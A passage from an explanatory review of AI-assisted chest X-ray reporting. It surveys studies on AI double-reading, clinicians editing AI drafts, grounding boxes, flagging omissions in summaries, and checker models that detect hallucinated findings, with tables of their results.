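A third option is to let the radiologist finish the report and then have software check it for omissions. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tried this on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. One part of the software looked for abnormalities in the image, and another extracted the findings from the signed report. If the image analysis detected something important that the report didn't mention, the software flagged the case and highlighted the area with a heatmap.

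| Stage | X-rays remaining |
|---|---|
| Analysed by the software | 25,104 |
| Flagged for a possible missed finding | 5,289 |
| Judged clinically relevant by a radiologist working for the software company | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospitals' own radiologists | 35 |

The confirmed misses made up 0.1% of all the X-rays and included 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces at the top of the lung and four consolidations. The software raised about 150 flags for each confirmed miss, but the company's radiologist dismissed most of them at a glance and reviewed all 5,289 flags in under five hours. That is less than nine minutes of the radiologist's time per confirmed miss, which seems reasonable for finding an unreported nodule.

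In this arrangement, a marked region can point to something the report left out, and it can't distract the radiologist during the first reading. But a doctor may already have acted on the signed report by the time a correction arrives.

The 0.1% is a minimum, because nobody checked the X-rays that the software didn't flag. The company's radiologist also spent about three seconds on each case, without access to earlier images, and may have dismissed some real misses. Topff and colleagues cite two previous studies that used AI to recheck X-rays reported as normal and found relevant misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of them.

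Radiologists had written these reports themselves. If they started from AI drafts and let some omissions through, a later check would have more to find. But that check would work only if the checking software could detect what the drafting software had missed, which is less likely if both were trained on the same data. The study was retrospective, so the radiologists didn't know that software would recheck their work. Radiologists who knew might search less carefully, as people did in Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment.

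## Have grounded reports themselves been tested with clinicians?

No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors clinicians catch in the same AI-written draft with and without its boxes. Researchers have asked clinicians what they think of the idea, and have studied how radiologists work with drafts that have no boxes, but neither kind of evidence can show whether a box helps a reader reject a false sentence.

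### Studies that came close

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) has most of what a test of grounded reports would need. Three radiologists produced reports by editing either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts, then planted one to three errors in half of the cases. This design lets researchers check whether each planted error remains in the final report.

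A study needs far fewer drafts if researchers plant errors instead of relying on natural ones. About 12% of MAIRA-X's drafts had a faulty sentence, so at that rate researchers would need more than 800 drafts to collect 100 faulty ones. If they planted errors in half the drafts, they would need 200.

However, comparing a draft with a template measures only the effect of having a draft. To test boxes, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same drafts with boxes added. A planted error has no box, but researchers could give the false sentence to a phrase-grounding model and use whatever box it returns. A model such as MedGrounder would sometimes return no box, which might itself make a reader suspicious.

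A radiologist reviewed 20 reports from MAIRA-2, a system built to write grounded reports, and kept, edited or deleted each sentence. Bannur and colleagues used those corrections to measure the model's accuracy, so they can't also show how many errors the radiologist missed.

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) borrowed this design to compare three sources of report text. One trainee radiologist judged 30 reports on ten X-rays without knowing their source. Here too, the study counted whatever the reader corrected as an error. Testing how well clinicians check reports requires a separate standard, such as planted errors, a panel of more experienced radiologists or a CT scan taken the same day.

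### What clinicians said they wanted

Bannur and colleagues' case for boxes draws on research by Yildirim and colleagues (2024), who asked radiologists and other clinicians about possible uses of vision-language models. The clinicians thought boxes would matter most for small or overlapping findings, for complex images and for readers who aren't imaging specialists.

The large gain on a rib fracture in the ChestAId experiment fits these preferences. But the clinicians were predicting what would help them, and nobody measured whether they were right. Models place boxes least accurately on small findings, and the ChestAId physicians who weren't radiologists were worse at sensing when the advice was wrong. Opinions can also be a poor guide to performance, since physicians in that experiment did better with boxes when the advice was correct but didn't rate it clearly more useful.

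### Drafts in a working hospital

The largest published study of AI drafts in routine care used a system that did not mark regions on the image. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. The radiologists used drafts for 11,980 X-rays, about four-fifths of which were chest X-rays. Each draft was ready within seconds of the X-ray and appeared as text in a template in the usual reporting software. The radiologist then checked and edited it.

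Radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds to complete a report with a draft, 15.5% less than the 189.2 seconds they had averaged on a matched set of X-rays before they started using drafts. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a department-wide speedup probably wasn't the cause. But the radiologists chose when to use the draft template, and they may have used it more often for straightforward X-rays.

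The clinicians edited the drafts before signing them. For a typical chest X-ray, the number of words added, deleted or replaced was 31% of the draft's length. For other parts of the body, it was 63%. Some of those edits must have corrected errors and others must have been stylistic, but we can't tell them apart from the word counts.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the final reports without knowing which half had been written with a draft. Huang and colleagues found no difference in clinical accuracy or in how often the reviewers noted an omission. Later corrections to signed reports were similarly rare, at 17 with drafts and 16 without.

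This is reassuring about large harms but not small ones. A simple comparison would need about 650 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in omissions as large as the one between MAIRA-X and radiologists, and this review had 400. Corrections to signed reports are an even weaker check, because they reflect only errors that somebody later noticed.

The study also tested whether software could use the drafts to find patients who urgently needed treatment for an unexpected pneumothorax. The software ran on 97,651 X-rays without alerting anyone. According to the radiologists' final reports, 33 patients met the criteria, and the software flagged 24 of them. For eight of the other nine, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, but the draft reported no significant pneumothorax.

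Those eight are the kind of finding clinicians said they would most like boxed. Grounding the same drafts wouldn't have boxed them, because a sentence that rules out a finding gets no box. The radiologist would have had to find the pneumothorax unaided and then correct the draft.

### Prefilled templates and where readers look

Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of six radiologists in training and two medical students at a German university hospital. Each read the same 35 bedside chest X-rays from intensive care three times, at least two weeks apart.

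In one session, readers typed reports in their own words. In another, they filled in a template, grading the severity of eight items, such as fluid around the left lung. In the third, an AI system had already filled in the grades, which readers could keep or change. The AI's suggestions appeared only in the template, and the X-ray beside it had no marks.

Khoobi and colleagues compared the readers' grades with the majority view of six more experienced radiologists. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

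| Measure | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Rapid eye movements over the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |

Most of the time saved came from the template. Readers typed their free-text reports, whereas radiologists usually dictate, so free-text reporting was probably slower than in normal work. The AI saved a further 12 seconds, but this saving wasn't statistically significant among the more experienced readers.

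The readers' eyes moved over the X-ray less than half as much with the AI-filled template as with free text. Much of that drop had already appeared with the empty template, so it doesn't confirm the fear that people stop looking when a machine has done the work. The study found no significant difference in gaze between the empty and AI-filled templates, but with eight readers it could have missed a modest one.

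The AI alone scored 0.81, so readers who accepted every suggestion would have agreed with the experts more than these readers did. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers thought critically about the suggestions. The readers evidently did, but on balance their changes moved the reports away from the experts' view.

The instructions may have contributed by describing the AI as a "work in progress" that could make mistakes. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* notes that six readers reported low trust in the AI and that people may override correct suggestions when a system is presented as experimental. Even so, the AI-filled template was the readers' favourite of the three.

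Boxes might have helped here. If a reader doubts a correct grade of "mild" for fluid on the left, a box could show the faint shadow that justifies it. Experiments on marked AI advice suggest that marks make readers more likely to accept correct advice. But the benefit here would have come from readers overruling the AI less often, so a hospital would also want to know how the same boxes affected readers when the grade was wrong.

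The template also limits which omissions the study can detect. Its eight items cover heart size, congestion, fluid, cloudy areas and partial collapse. A nodule behind the heart isn't on the list, so a reader could miss one without lowering their agreement with the experts.

### Faster reading and growing acceptance

In a 2025 study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, five radiologists worked with AI reports on 756 chest X-rays from a public collection. KARA-CXR, a research system from the Korean company Kakao Brain, wrote the reports, which gave findings without conclusions or recommendations. There is no sign that it also showed the radiologists marked regions on the images. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says that reading times fell and that the share of AI reports radiologists approved without changes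 rose considerably during the study.

Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues think the rise suggests growing confidence in the AI. The radiologists may have learned which of the system's habits were harmless and stopped rewriting acceptable sentences, or they may have been checking less carefully. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to compare how many false sentences the radiologists approved early and late in the study. They call for research on how growing confidence affects radiologists' decisions.

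AI drafts can also help radiologists detect more abnormalities. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a reader study in which sensitivity rose with AI drafts from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest, between the lungs) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the lining around the lungs.

The first of those gains is a useful comparison for boxes. The mediastinum is large and always in the same place, so the readers who had missed the widening could already find the right part of the image. They needed something to make them consider whether it was widened, and since a few words can do that, boxes would have to improve on what the text already achieves.

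### Aidoc's First Read

First Read is the closest of these systems to the American market, but it remains investigational. Its breakthrough designation covers only four life-threatening findings, although the product is meant to analyse chest X-rays broadly. When it announced the designation, Aidoc (2026) listed automation bias among the known risks of using generative AI to write reports.

Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent specialists rated radiologists' reports without knowing which ones First Read had helped with. They used an adapted version of RADPEER, a scale the ACR developed for radiologists to grade each other's work.

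| Reviewers' verdict | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chest X-ray report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Agreed with the CT report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |

If First Read caused these differences, it prevented about one important discrepancy in every 67 chest X-rays and one in every 50 CT scans. That would be a better result than Northwestern's, where accuracy stayed the same. But the differences show First Read's effect only if the two sets of reports involved similar patients and similarly skilled radiologists.

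The results don't help settle whether boxes are useful, because they compare radiologists who had the whole product with radiologists who had none of it. Even if First Read had marked every finding on the image, this comparison couldn't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the text.

### MAIRA-2 without its boxes

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger studies in which radiologists judged AI reports. It included MAIRA-2, but with its boxes switched off. The study used chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul who also had a CT scan the same day. Five AI models wrote a report on each X-ray. Three chest radiologists rated those reports and the hospital's original one while viewing the X-ray, without knowing the source of each report.

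The researchers write in the supplement that they ran MAIRA-2 "without grounding option" because, according to its model card, the quality of the report "only differs slightly". That is a fair reason when comparing text, and it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that MAIRA-2's sentences are about equally accurate with or without grounding. But the boxes could still have changed what the three radiologists noticed.

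In the table, a serious disagreement is one the radiologist considered both unacceptable and likely to matter clinically. A usable report is one that needed at most minor edits.

| Source of the report | Serious disagreement | Usable | Contained unsupported information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
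| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

The last column shows what Lim and colleagues call hallucination, which they define more narrowly than most papers do. They use the term only for information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image, a measurement in centimetres or a remark about the patient's history. They would count an invented pneumothorax as a disagreement.

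MAIRA-2 did worst on this measure. Its boxes would probably not have helped much, since they do little to expose unsupported comparisons. The test also put MAIRA-2 at a disadvantage. The model can use earlier images, a side view and the reason for the examination, but the researchers left those inputs blank for every model that could accept them.

AIRead, the only model to beat the hospital's radiologists on serious disagreements, uses image regions internally. Its image encoder locates areas that may be abnormal and sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and the language model writes the report from that output. The regions may not explain its accuracy, because AIRead's developers also had about 14 million X-rays with reports to train it on, compared with MAIRA-2's 510,000. AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, is among the study's listed affiliations.

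The radiologists' own score should also be interpreted cautiously, because residents had written about three-quarters of the original reports and the median length was five words. Reports that short leave out a great deal. MedGemma's reports had a median of 275 words, so the judges may have been able to tell from the length which reports a person had written.

The three judges often disagreed about which reports contained a serious error, with a kappa of 0.39. They disagreed with 30.3% of the radiologists' reports in ways likely to matter, counting understandable disagreements. In Aidoc's evaluation, the equivalent figure for chest X-rays read without AI was 4.8%, on an adapted version of the same scale. The Seoul patients were sick enough to need a CT scan, which explains some of the difference, but such rates clearly depend heavily on the graders and the patients sampled.

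### A parallel from written summaries

The closest test of linking claims to evidence comes from medical documents, where the evidence is text. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built software that checks AI-written summaries of medical records and conversations. It puts a red flag on summary sentences that the source doesn't seem to support, and a blue flag on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary.

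A language model rates every source sentence five times on its importance and on whether the summary covers it, and the software places a blue flag on sentences that pass a threshold on both ratings. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds using documents with known errors, so that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions should go unflagged.

Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, 37 with the flags and 38 without. The documents were doctor–patient conversations and records of hospital stays. The clinicians had to highlight important content missing from the summary and edit the summary.

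| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions flagged or highlighted | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The gain in the first row is large partly because an omission counted as covered if the software flagged it, whether or not the clinician responded. The clinicians' own highlighting rose by 9.9 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The other 18.7 points of the gain came from omissions that the software had flagged and the clinicians had not highlighted. They may have seen no need to highlight something that was already blue, or they may have ignored it.

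The edited summaries would help decide between these explanations, but no clinician scored them. Bedi and colleagues did use software to check them again for omissions, and the number had fallen by similar amounts with and without flags. So the flags showed clinicians more of the missing content, but didn't clearly lead them to add more of it to the final text.

Encouragingly, the clinicians found 22.3% of the omissions beyond those the software had flagged, so they hadn't stopped searching for themselves. In the mammography experiments, readers using software missed more of the cancers it left unmarked. The task may explain the difference, since these clinicians were explicitly told to look for missing content and had more than 11 minutes for each document, whereas a radiologist may spend less than a minute on a chest X-ray.

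Less encouragingly, clinicians edited false sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had flagged them. A red flag is an explicit warning, whereas a box looks the same beside true and false sentences. If warnings don't prompt more corrections, boxes would have to help in another way, by making the evidence quicker to inspect. The comparison is rough, because false sentences were uncommon in these summaries and the clinicians were mainly looking for omissions.

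The standard for identifying errors was also imperfect. GPT-5 judged which omissions were real, guided by a human-written summary, and a smaller model from the same family produced the ratings used for the flags. If both models tend to miss the same omissions, the flags will look more complete than they are. In a separate check, GPT-5 agreed with clinicians about omissions nearly as well as two clinicians agreed with each other.

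The blue flags point out omissions, which boxes in a grounded report can't do. Bedi and colleagues could build the flags because a medical record is already divided into sentences that software can rate one by one. An X-ray has no such divisions, so software would have to detect the nodule behind the heart before it could warn that the draft had left it out.

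## Can software use image regions to flag errors before a clinician reads the report?

Software can catch many false findings by searching the image for each finding in the draft. But errors are rare in good drafts, so most flags would probably be false alarms. The experiments below measured the software's performance, not how clinicians respond to its flags.

The approach adds a second model, the checker, between the system that drafts the report and the clinician. The checker tries to locate each finding from the draft in the image and flags the sentence if it can't. If the flags were reliable, a clinician could concentrate on the few sentences it flagged. A phrase-grounding model such as MedGrounder isn't enough on its own, because it learned from true sentences and a checker must also learn to recognize false ones.

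### Training a checker on false findings

Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, built a checker in four steps:

1. **Extract findings and locations.** Software reduces each sentence of a radiologist's report to short entries in a standard vocabulary, such as "yes, pulmonary edema, right lung". Another program finds that part of the chest on the X-ray and draws a box around it.
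2. **Create false pairs.** The software alters each true entry in three ways. It reverses the finding ("no edema"), moves its box to a place where the same finding occurred in another patient, or substitutes a finding that the report doesn't mention, such as a lung cyst. The largest dataset, Chest ImaGenome, supplied 1.6 million true pairs and 27 million false ones.
3. **Train the model.** The model receives an X-ray and a finding, without the box. It learns to output a box and a verdict on whether the finding is real.
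4. **Compare the output with the draft.** The software extracts the findings from a new draft in the same way. It reports an error if the model's verdict is "false" or if the model's box doesn't match the location in the draft.

In the invented draft, the checker should return "false" for the pneumothorax. If the draft had put the consolidation in the right lung, the checker's box should appear on the left.

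The model's verdicts were correct for 90% to 94% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Its boxes had a mean IoU of 0.49 to 0.57 with the reference boxes, about the level of agreement between two radiologists in PadChest-GR.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because false pairs greatly outnumber true ones. MS-CXR had 24,338 false pairs and 2,247 true ones. If the test portion had the same mix, a checker that called every pair false would have been right 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the trained model. The test mix may have been more even, since an older classifier scored only 78% on the same dataset.

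### What the concordance of 0.997 measures

Mahmood and colleagues then ran the checker on reports from seven systems, including RGRG and MAIRA-2. They calculated an error score that combines false findings with wrong locations, once from the checker's output and once from the datasets' reference annotations, and averaged each score over all the images. On Chest ImaGenome, for example, MAIRA-2's reports averaged 0.619 using the checker's output and 0.633 using the reference annotations.

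Seven systems and four datasets gave 28 such pairs of averages. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers match exactly, was 0.997. The checker could therefore help a hospital estimate, without reference reports, how error-prone a drafting system is.

But matching averages don't show that the checker flags the right sentences. If it wrongly flagged the consolidation in the invented draft and accepted the pneumothorax, it would count one false finding, the same number as the reference. Over hundreds of images, wrong flags and missed errors can cancel out in this way, though a clinician would still have to deal with each of them.

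The checker also receives only the findings stated in the draft, so it can't flag the nodule that the draft omits. Mahmood and colleagues leave detecting omissions to future work.

### Comparing a claim with a deliberately wrong one

A model may draw a box with high confidence for something that isn't there. Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, try to detect this by requesting a second box for something that should be elsewhere. For example, if an AI's answer mentions the left kidney, their software also requests a box for the right kidney. If both boxes land in the same place, the first is suspect.

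A small vision-language model draws the boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. One way to measure confidence is to have the model draw a box several times, with some randomness, and see how well the results agree. The software then calculates an uncertainty score:

*U* = 1 − (*s* − IoU × *c*)

Here *s* is the confidence in the claim's box, *c* is the confidence in the counterpart's box, and IoU is the overlap between the two boxes. The software flags the claim if *U* exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of about 0.6 worked well.

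In one example, an AI falsely described "a normal right kidney". The model located it with a confidence of 0.536, which alone would give an uncertainty of 0.464, too low to flag the claim. But the model also located the counterpart, "thoracic cavity", in an overlapping region with a confidence of 0.954. That raised the uncertainty to 0.815, high enough to flag the claim.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 1,904 pairs of scans and AI-written text from four models. About half the texts were false.

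| Type of scan | False claims caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 92–97% | 90–94% |
| CT | 60–63% | 60–68% |

Flagging at random would be right about half the time, so the CT results are modest. Song and colleagues write that their method had the highest precision (the share of flags that were right) on both types of scan, but their results contradict this for two of the four models on CT.

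The researchers also induced the errors, using labels that contradicted the correct ones. The detector makes a similar swap, so it may do worse on errors that arise naturally. The test included no chest X-rays.

The counterpart box mattered most when the software measured confidence by drawing a box several times and checking how consistent the results were. Without the counterpart box, false claims tended to score higher than true ones because their boxes were more consistent. A consistent box is therefore poor evidence that a finding exists.

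The method could miss false findings on chest X-rays. For the invented "right apical pneumothorax", the natural counterpart is "left apical pneumothorax". A model that relied only on the wording would draw one box at the top of each lung. If the boxes did not overlap and the confidence was 0.9, the uncertainty would be only 0.1, and the false finding would not be flagged.

### Regions drawn on blank images

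A region can count as evidence for a finding only if the model draws no region when the finding is absent. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested SAM3, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, in *Detect Before You Leap*. SAM3 sometimes marked regions on unrelated or entirely black images, and it missed some subtle features that were present. They gave examples rather than a rate, but concluded that such regions were too unreliable to use alone as a test.

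The problem arises partly because segmentation models have no built-in way to mark something as absent, a limitation that *Beyond Masks* (2026) points out. In the paper's example, a model outlined a kidney in the fat left behind after surgeons had removed the organ.

In *MedVeriSeg*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior in medical models that take written requests. They noticed that a model's internal response tended to be concentrated when the target was present and scattered when it wasn't. But a score based on this pattern sorted only 57 of 101 cases correctly, little better than guessing, so they added other AI models to help judge each request.

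Training can teach a model not to treat a request to locate a finding as evidence that the finding is present. *XFlow* (2026) does this with a chest X-ray task in which the correct answer is sometimes an empty region. Mahmood and colleagues' separate true-or-false output has a similar purpose.

Even a well-placed region may not be enough for software to tell whether a finding is correct. In *EviGround-CT*, Li, Ni and Li (2026) had a model mark the evidence for 137 findings in AI-written chest CT reports. They counted 50 as supported, but only by comparing the marked regions with reference outlines, which wouldn't exist for a new patient. The outlines also missed some real findings, so the other 87 weren't necessarily false.

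### Passing tests without using the patient's report

Checkers can also do well for the wrong reason. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues showed this with text-only checkers in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026). Their framework, BRACE, trains software to compare an AI-written statement with the radiologist's report and a passage cited from a reference work, but not with the X-ray. It needs an existing report, so it couldn't check the first draft for a new patient.

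Standard tests remove or replace the cited passage and measure any drop in performance. These tests leave the patient's report unchanged, so a checker that ignores the report can still pass. Without access to the report, one simple word-frequency method separated supported from unsupported statements better than five large language models with no special training for the task.

BRACE therefore includes contradicted examples in its training data. Each pairs a statement and a suitable citation with the report of a patient for whom the statement is false, so the error is apparent only from the report.

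The table shows the share of contradicted statements that checkers wrongly accepted. For each checker, the researchers set the threshold so that it accepted 90% of supported statements.

| Source of the false statements | Trained with contradicted examples | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Errors inserted by a language model | 23.9% on average | 83.0% on average |
| Six report generators | 27.3–57.8% | 69.5–99.3% |

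Even the checkers trained with contradicted examples seemed to do worse on errors the generators made than on errors inserted artificially, although the two sets of statements were about different collections of X-rays. Tests on artificial errors may therefore overstate how well checkers work.

An equivalent test for an image checker would swap the X-ray, as the image-use audit did. Mahmood and colleagues' training data partly does this, since edema is true of some X-rays and false of others. But their random substitutions probably include many rare findings, so the model could learn to label those false without using the image. All four versions of the model they compared received the image, so the comparison can't show how much the image contributed.

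### Would the checker make the same mistakes?

A checker is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the drafting system. Suppose the drafting system produces 100 false findings and the checker normally misses 10% of them, so ten would get through. If 40 of the 100 came from features that mislead both models, such as skin folds, all 40 would get through, along with six of the other 60.

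A checker and a report-writing system are more likely to make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data. Mahmood and colleagues' checker was trained on Chest ImaGenome, as was RGRG, one of the seven systems it checked. The checker also started from an encoder that came from the same earlier work as CheXRepair, another of the seven. If radiologists in the training data often mislabeled a certain kind of shadow as pneumonia, both the checker and the report-writing system could learn to do the same.

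Li and colleagues found that their checker worked better with its own image encoder. It supported 36.5% of the generated findings, compared with 29.9% when it shared an encoder with the report generator. This favours separate models, which may work better because they make different mistakes or because a shared encoder does each task less well.

### What would a clinician do with the flags?

Song and colleagues made half the claims in their test false, whereas about 26 in every 1,000 sentences in MAIRA-X's drafts were faulty. The table shows the estimated results if a checker performed as well on MAIRA-X's drafts as Song and colleagues' method did on each type of scan.

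| Performance level | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Flags that are right | Faulty sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on MRI | 25 | 80 | 24% | 1 |
| As on CT | 16 | 350 | 4% | 10 |

At the MRI level, a radiologist would check about 105 flagged sentences instead of 1,000, and about three in four would be correct. At the CT level, there would be so many false alarms that radiologists might start dismissing the flags.

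The time saved depends on how much less carefully the radiologist checks the unflagged sentences. Automation bias could do harm here, because the radiologist may assume the software has confirmed any sentence without a flag, much like an unmarked area on a mammogram. Bedi and colleagues' study of written summaries suggests that correct flags may also not help much.

Software could correct the draft itself instead of relying on the clinician's response. In *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) used software to delete the words describing a flagged finding, then used a language model to repair the sentence.

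*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) tested automatic correction on 4,145 chest X-rays. The system uses a classifier and heatmaps, rather than boxes, to decide which findings to remove. It raised the precision of MedGemma's reports from 19.2% to 46.8%, averaged over 14 labels. Part of that gain came from normal X-rays, as the share correctly reported as having no abnormality rose from 14.5% to 67.2%.

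The system also removed true findings. The published rates imply that it cut false pneumothorax findings from about 340 to 28 and true ones from 32 to 15. In MAIRA-2's reports, the share of pleural effusions correctly reported fell from 78.6% to 37.6%.

If software deletes a true finding, the reader may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Flagging the finding would at least leave it in the draft, where a radiologist could compare it with the X-ray and decide to keep it.
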